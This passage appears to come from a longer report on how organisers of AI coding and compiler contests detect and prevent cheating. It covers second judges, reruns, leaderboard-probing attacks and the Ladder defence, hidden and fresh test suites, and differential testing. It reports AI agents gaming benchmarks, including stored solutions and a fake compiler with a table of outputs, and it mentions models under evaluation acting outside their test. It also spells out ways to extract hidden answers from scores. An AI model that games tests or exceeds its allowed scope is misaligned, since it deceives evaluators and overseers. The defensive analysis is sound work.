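Using a second judge also helps. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two models from different companies to judge each GPU program independently, and let them answer "uncertain". The audit confirmed six hacks that had passed both hidden tests and a fairer speed comparison.

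People are better placed to decide unfamiliar cases, but they can't read everything. METR (2026) had more than a thousand extremely long logs to examine when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models under evaluation acted outside their test. It left much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents".

OpenAI combined all three kinds of check in Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, using ten minutes on eight GPUs. *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, sometimes hundreds in a day. An AI bot flagged doubtful ones for people to review. OpenAI then reran every entry on the main leaderboard and checked that it had been a record when submitted.

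The human reviewers were needed for borderline entries. One such program adapted to the test text as it ran, but only to passages on which it had already been scored, and OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI gives no error rates for the bot, so it's unclear how well splitting the reviews between the bot and humans worked.

Rerunning an entry catches altered time limits, invented results and lucky runs. It wouldn't have caught OB-1's stored solutions, because the agent would have read the same recordings and passed again. Someone has to open the package to find those, as Monk Z did. Both checks take a lot of resources, but organisers can reserve them for entries that would take the top places and use automatic rules for the rest.

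When entrants use agents, it also matters how quickly invalid entries are removed. In Parameter Golf, some entries that broke the rules got unusually good scores, and other participants' agents copied the idea and kept developing it. An invalid entry that stays on the leaderboard for a week can therefore lead to many invalid variants, even from people who never meant to cheat.

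## Hidden tests, fresh tests and limited feedback

Even if the harness is secure and no file or website reveals the answers, an entrant can work out hidden answers from its own scores. Organisers can slow this down by reporting less, or avoid it by making new tests once the programs are finished. Either way, they withhold information from the public, which makes errors in the tests harder to notice.

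### What each score gives away

Suppose a contest used the Lean Kernel Arena's 247 scored proofs, published the proofs but not which ones were valid, and reported only how many each entrant judged correctly. (The real Arena publishes everything.) An entrant could submit a program that recognises each file and returns a stored answer. The first version accepts all 247 proofs and scores 150. The second rejects one proof and accepts the rest. A score of 151 would mean that proof is invalid, and 149 would mean it is valid.

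Each further submission shows whether one more proof is valid. The first submission revealed the total number of valid proofs, so the last outcome can be worked out from that total and the other outcomes, and 247 submissions reveal all 247. At three submissions a day per account, that takes 83 days with one account or nine days with ten.

Changing two answers at a time is quicker. If the score moves by two, the entrant has settled both proofs with one submission. If it stays the same, one proof is valid and the other isn't, and the entrant needs another submission to find out which. When valid and invalid proofs are about equally common, a pair takes 1.5 submissions on average, so the whole suite takes about 186 submissions, or 62 days. No method can guarantee success in fewer than 32 submissions, because a score can take only 248 values.

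A parser's tests reveal much less, because the expected outcome is a whole tree and a wrong guess rules out only one of a huge number of possible trees.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, often work like the imaginary one above. Entrants see the test inputs, submit a list of answers and get a score based on some of the tests. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on such leaderboards that needs far fewer submissions than there are tests. When the answers are yes or no, it goes like this:

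1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each test, take the majority answer among the kept lists.

Each kept list agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With *k* submissions and *n* tests, the final list beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). For 400 submissions and 4,000 tests, a rough calculation gives 57%, while changing one answer at a time would reach about 55%. On new tests, the voted list would still score 50%.

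Rounding the scores helps little. Reporting whole percentages would hide a change to one answer in 4,000, but the vote still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, or 1.6 points here. Hiding the inputs doesn't stop the attack either. A program can compute a random-looking answer from each file's contents, so its developer can hold the same vote without seeing the tests.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the entrant's best published score. If the new score is better by more than a chosen margin *η*, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of *η*. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score. An entrant whose random list scores 51% instead of 50% therefore can't tell that it got lucky. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the published score can improve only about 1/*η* times, however many submissions the entrant makes.

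They define a leaderboard's error as the difference between the published best score and the true score of the best program submitted so far, where the true score is what the program would get on an unlimited supply of similar tests. After *k* submissions, the chance that the error exceeds *ε* + *η* is at most

exp(−2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) ln(4*k*/*η*) + 1).

The term −2*ε*²*n* accounts for luck in the choice of tests, which matters less as *n* grows. The middle term counts the different histories of published scores an entrant could have reacted to. A smaller margin gives finer scores but allows more histories. With a well-chosen margin, the error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so extra submissions barely increase it. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the voting attack grows with √*k*. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log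 *k* / *n*).

This guarantee is weak for suites of ordinary size. With 247 submissions and 8,888 tests, the number the OCaml HTML parser passed, the best margin guarantees an error below about 16 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 247 tests, the bound is about 55 points, which is useless.

The Ladder did much better than that in simulations. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its margin from how much two submissions' results differ, test by test, and adapted the voting attack to it. The published score was still no further off than expected from the luckiest of *k* random lists.

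They then used the rule to rescore 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams in a real Kaggle contest. The ranking hardly changed, apart from a few swaps in the top ten. Entrants had hardly fitted their work to the leaderboard, so the result shows only that the rule does honest entrants little harm.

Such fitting seems less common than one might fear. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, were surprised by studies in which rankings on heavily reused tests mostly carried over to new data, including the hidden parts of Kaggle contests. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who check only whether their latest version is clearly better than the last are in effect following the Ladder's rule. An automated search that submits hundreds of versions and keeps the highest scorer doesn't follow that rule,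 as the fake C compiler with its table of stored outputs showed.

The proof assumes that the tests are independent random draws from one population and that each test's result lies within fixed limits. Conformance suites often break these assumptions. People choose conformance tests to cover odd cases and often write several close variants, and there may be no wider population of tests for a "true score" to describe. Pass or fail results lie within fixed limits, but a program's running time or cost may not.

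Finally, the simple version assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, calculates that the number of tests needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if an entrant has ten accounts, the organisers need ten times as many tests. Blum and Hardt's stricter version, which keeps one best score for each place in the ranking, avoids this problem.

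### Paradigm's compiler contest

The investment firm Paradigm opened a contest in July 2026 that uses several of these limits. Entrants improve Solidus, a compiler for the small programs, called contracts, that run on a blockchain. Running a contract costs a fee measured in gas, and the record belongs to whoever makes the compiled contracts cheapest. Paradigm's *How it works* sets out the procedure:

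1. The entrant tries out changes on a public collection of contracts.
2. A public check confirms that the compiler still has a Lean proof of correctness, that the proof rests on three standard axioms and nothing else, and that the entrant hasn't altered the theorem or the harness.
3. A private machine without network access repeats these checks, compiles a hidden set of contracts and runs fixed transactions on them.
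4. The machine reports one number, the total gas.
5. A total at least 0.1% below the record becomes the new record.

Each account gets three private runs a day, according to Paradigm's *Submit a record*. Paradigm never publishes results for individual contracts, and calls this "anti-overfitting design".

Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) lists 13 records set between 25 and 30 July, which together cut the total by 33%, from 90,698,381 gas to 60,779,473. One submission cut the total by 18.76%, while the most recent record cut it by only 0.16%. An account that used every run from the opening on 22 July would have had 27 runs by 30 July, far too few to rebuild the hidden suite bit by bit.

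Unlike the Ladder's rule, the 0.1% minimum only decides who takes the record. The private machine still reports the exact total for a run that falls short, and an eight-digit number can carry a lot of information. For example, an entrant could make the compiler add a useless instruction to every contract that multiplies two numbers. The contracts would still work correctly, and any rise in the total would show that hidden contracts use multiplication. This attack is hypothetical, and the machine could block most of it by repeating the entrant's old total unless the new one was at least 0.1% lower.

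The hidden contracts mainly measure cost, because the proof is supposed to rule out wrong output. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* warns that entrants will probably be able to exploit subtle gaps in the verification. The theorem also covers only the output the compiler produces, so it doesn't apply when the compiler refuses to compile a contract. An entrant could therefore drop support for a rarely used feature without invalidating the proof. The hidden suite would reveal this only if one of its contracts used that feature.

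### Tests that don't exist until the deadline

In the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that fix software bugs, Konwinski offered $1 million for the first open-source system to score above 90%. The final test set did not exist while people were preparing their entries. In March 2025, Konwinski announced in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams had entered and that he would now begin collecting the tests. The organisers froze the entries for three months, then ran them on bug reports that had appeared on GitHub during that time.

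The best score in the K Prize's first results was 7.5%, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. That is far below the SWE-bench scores of the time, but the gap doesn't measure how much leaked answers had inflated the SWE-bench scores, because the two tests also favoured different models. The K Prize ran entries offline with limited computing power, which favoured small open models, while the largest commercial models had set the records on SWE-bench. The K Prize result is also old by now.

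Nobody can leak or probe a test that doesn't exist yet, but entrants wait months for a score and can't use it to improve the same entry. The organisers of a conformance contest also have to make the new tests, because a finished standard doesn't come with a supply of them, whereas GitHub receives new bug reports every day.

### Random programs and a vote

Testers can generate inputs at random and compare the outputs of several programs built to the same specification, a method called differential testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues used it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), with a tool called Csmith. Csmith generates a random C program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers and runs each compiled version. The tester doesn't need to know the correct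 checksum in advance, because if two versions print the same checksum and a third prints a different one, the compiler that produced the third is probably wrong.

The main difficulty is generating random programs that have only one correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as using an invalid memory address, after which a compiler may do anything. It also lists 52 cases in which compilers may choose among several behaviours. Csmith has to avoid all the undefined behaviour, and either avoid the other cases or make sure the compiler's choice can't affect the checksum. Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested both crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code. One of them was CompCert, a verified compiler, whose bugs were in parts the proof didn't cover.

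In 2026, people tried the same approach on Carlini's AI-written C compiler, which had passed nearly all of the GCC torture tests. Regehr (2026), whose research group made Csmith, cites results posted on the project's GitHub page. The compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and failed on 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a newer generator from the same group.

Regehr's shortened version of one failing program depends on the line `b = a / (long)3;`, where `a` is 3,357,492,005. The correct value of `b` is 1,119,164,001. But `a` is an unsigned 32-bit number, and it exceeds the signed maximum of 2,147,483,647. A compiler that treats it as signed reads it as −937,475,291 and gets −312,491,763. Regehr found a bug of this sort in a shortcut the compiler uses to divide by a fixed number. If the compilers' answers were compared by majority, GCC and Clang would both give the correct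 one, and the wrong answer would be in the minority.

Regehr had OpenAI's Codex fix each bug that YARPGen exposed. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs turned up no more wrong code. Neither did about 200,000 Csmith programs, which had played no part in the repairs. This is good evidence that Codex had fixed the underlying faults instead of patching individual tests. By the usual statistical rule, no failures in 200,000 tests means the true failure rate on such programs is probably below 1 in 67,000.

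The qualification "such programs" is important because the 2011 version of Csmith didn't generate text strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or several other common features. It also generates only valid programs, so it could never have revealed that Carlini's compiler accepts many invalid ones. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other methods still found large numbers of bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had almost stopped finding them. A generator stops finding bugs partly because the programs it tends to produce don't trigger the remaining ones.

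Voting also fails when most of the programs give the same wrong answer, as two Lean checkers did on July's false proof.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

A tester with only one compiler can change an input in a way that must leave the output the same. In HTML, `<p>One<p>Two` and `<p>One</p><p>Two</p>` must produce the same tree, so a parser that gives two different trees is wrong about at least one. For the division program, a tester could have the number 3 read from a file instead of writing it into the code. The table shows the value of `b` for three imaginary compilers:

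| Compiler | 3 in the code | 3 read from a file |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,119,164,001 | 1,119,164,001 |
| Wrong only for fixed divisors | −312,491,763 | 1,119,164,001 |
| Wrong for every divisor | −312,491,763 | −312,491,763 |

The comparison exposes the second compiler but misses the third, which is consistently wrong. A vote among several compilers would catch both.

For compilers, a common change is to remove or alter code that never runs on the chosen input. In the discussion thread *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, researchers who developed this method list 1,602 bugs reported in GCC and LLVM, of which 1,007 had been fixed. This count doesn't make the method better than Csmith, because compiler developers had already had several years to remove the bugs Csmith could find, as Regehr noted in an online discussion.

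### New tests from the specification

The oldest method is to read the specification and write down what follows from it. The C standard, for example, has a rule for dividing numbers of different types. Under that rule, on a machine where `long` has 64 bits, `a` keeps its value when the compiler converts it, so the answer must be 1,119,164,001 regardless of what any compiler prints. This method can catch a mistake that every existing program shares, and it can test whether a program rejects invalid input. But someone has to think of testing division with a large unsigned number and read the rule correctly.

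Language models now do much of this work. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models study open-source projects and write a specification and a hidden test suite for each. A reference implementation must pass the whole suite, and versions with planted faults or forbidden shortcuts must fail. For example, a TOML parser must let users supply their own function for reading decimal numbers. The test supplies a function that stores decimals exactly, then checks that 0.1 comes out as exactly 0.1 and that the parser doesn't use the function for whole numbers.

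Agents get no feedback from the hidden tests, which run on a separate, offline copy of the submitted work. GPT-6 Astra still passed every test on 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 14, each in its better setup. So hidden tests don't always lead to near-zero scores like those on ProgramBench in May, although newer models and much fuller specifications both help explain the difference. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because 11 of the tasks come from well-known projects that the models have likely seen in training.

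The planted faults show only that a suite catches the faults somebody thought to plant. Egashira and colleagues found that model-written suites can miss many others.

Organisers can also have entrants write the tests. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* describes a contest to find contracts that behave differently under the standard compiler and a formal Lean description of the language. Entrants supply a contract and the call to make. The harness runs it both ways and measures the results itself, so entrants gain nothing by claiming a difference that doesn't exist.

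Each new bug earns one point, and the organisers' agent fixes it. After that, submitting the same bug in a different contract earns nothing, because the two results now agree. The contest excludes differences in gas and a few other details that the formal description doesn't cover. It also treats the standard compiler as correct, so a bug in that compiler would count as a fault in the description.

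### What secrecy costs

Yu and colleagues could find SWE-bench's weak tests because the tests were public. If the tests had been secret, only the organisers could have found the weak ones, and they would have had less reason to look.

Entrants also lose the chance to object to a test when it is secret. When nanoda lost a point on the Arena's borderline test, its developer could see which test it was. If the tests had been secret, the developer would have seen only a slightly low total, with no specific test to dispute. People who aren't competing can't use secret tests either. Stenström could build JustHTML without knowing HTML5 properly because html5lib-tests was public.

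Hidden tests can also leak, usually to only some of the entrants. Sculley and colleagues recall a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes in which a research paper described the hidden test data and included a graph of it. A few teams found the paper and used it. Commercial AI models raise a similar problem because they run on their makers' servers, so organisers have to send the test questions to the company and trust it not to keep them.

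Sculley and colleagues would nevertheless choose secrecy. They argue that a test of a generative AI model should count as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. By that rule, no published, unchanging benchmark can be trusted for long. If a benchmark can't be both reproducible by others and robust against leaks, they would give up reproducibility. They want to replace fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new contests, in which many teams face the same unseen tasks at once. All of them worked at Kaggle, which runs such contests and would benefit from this conclusion.

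Their argument is strong for judging whether a model can handle something new, but much weaker for judging whether a particular HTML parser follows the standard. By their rule, html5lib-tests and test262 leaked long ago, yet a parser that fails those tests is still wrong, and its developer needs to see which ones it fails. A pass means less than it would on hidden tests, but testing on a few thousand fresh random pages can make up for much of the difference.

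Some contests can safely publish everything. In one run by the Ethereum Foundation (2026), entrants prove increasingly strong lower bounds on the security of a cryptographic method. The theorem and the harness are public, but there are no sample inputs to memorise because the score is the bound itself. The Foundation argues that many independent teams make faster progress on an open problem than any single team. Publishing everything is safe here only if the proof checker is sound, and Lean's checker needed several repairs this summer.

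### Keeping tests secret for a while

Most contests don't have to choose permanently between secret and public tests. Sculley and colleagues describe two partial solutions. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of whether models stick to a supplied document, publishes half of its tests and keeps the other half private. Outsiders can inspect the public half, and a model that scores much higher on that half than on the private one may have trained on the answers. LiveBench regularly adds new questions, keeps the latest ones private and can release the older ones.

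A contest with rounds can publish each suite when the round closes, as the Arena plans to do with its archived tests and results. Entrants can then dispute individual tests, and developers elsewhere get a larger public suite. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, from the archive of a past software security contest, lists the scores for one round and the test programs the organisers had added or removed. Records like these let outsiders tell whether a team's score fell because its program got worse or because the tests changed.

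Publishing the hidden suite late still requires people to trust the organisers while the round is open. Organisers can reduce the trust needed by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the suite at the start. When they release the suite, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody swapped tests to favour an entrant. If the tests are random, organisers can publish the generator at the start and draw its starting number by public lottery after the deadline.

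Replacing the tests after each release takes the most work. Yang and colleagues put the human work on *Zero2Repo* at one to two hours of inspection per task, so a new round of 17 tasks would take a person about a week at most. They released the current hidden suites along with the harness, and plan to base later versions on newer projects, or on private ones where possible.

New tests may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. Organisers can correct for this by keeping the previous round's programs and running them on the new suite. If an unchanged parser scored 90% last time and 84% now, the new suite is 6 points harder for it, and a new parser that scores 88% on that suite may well be an improvement.
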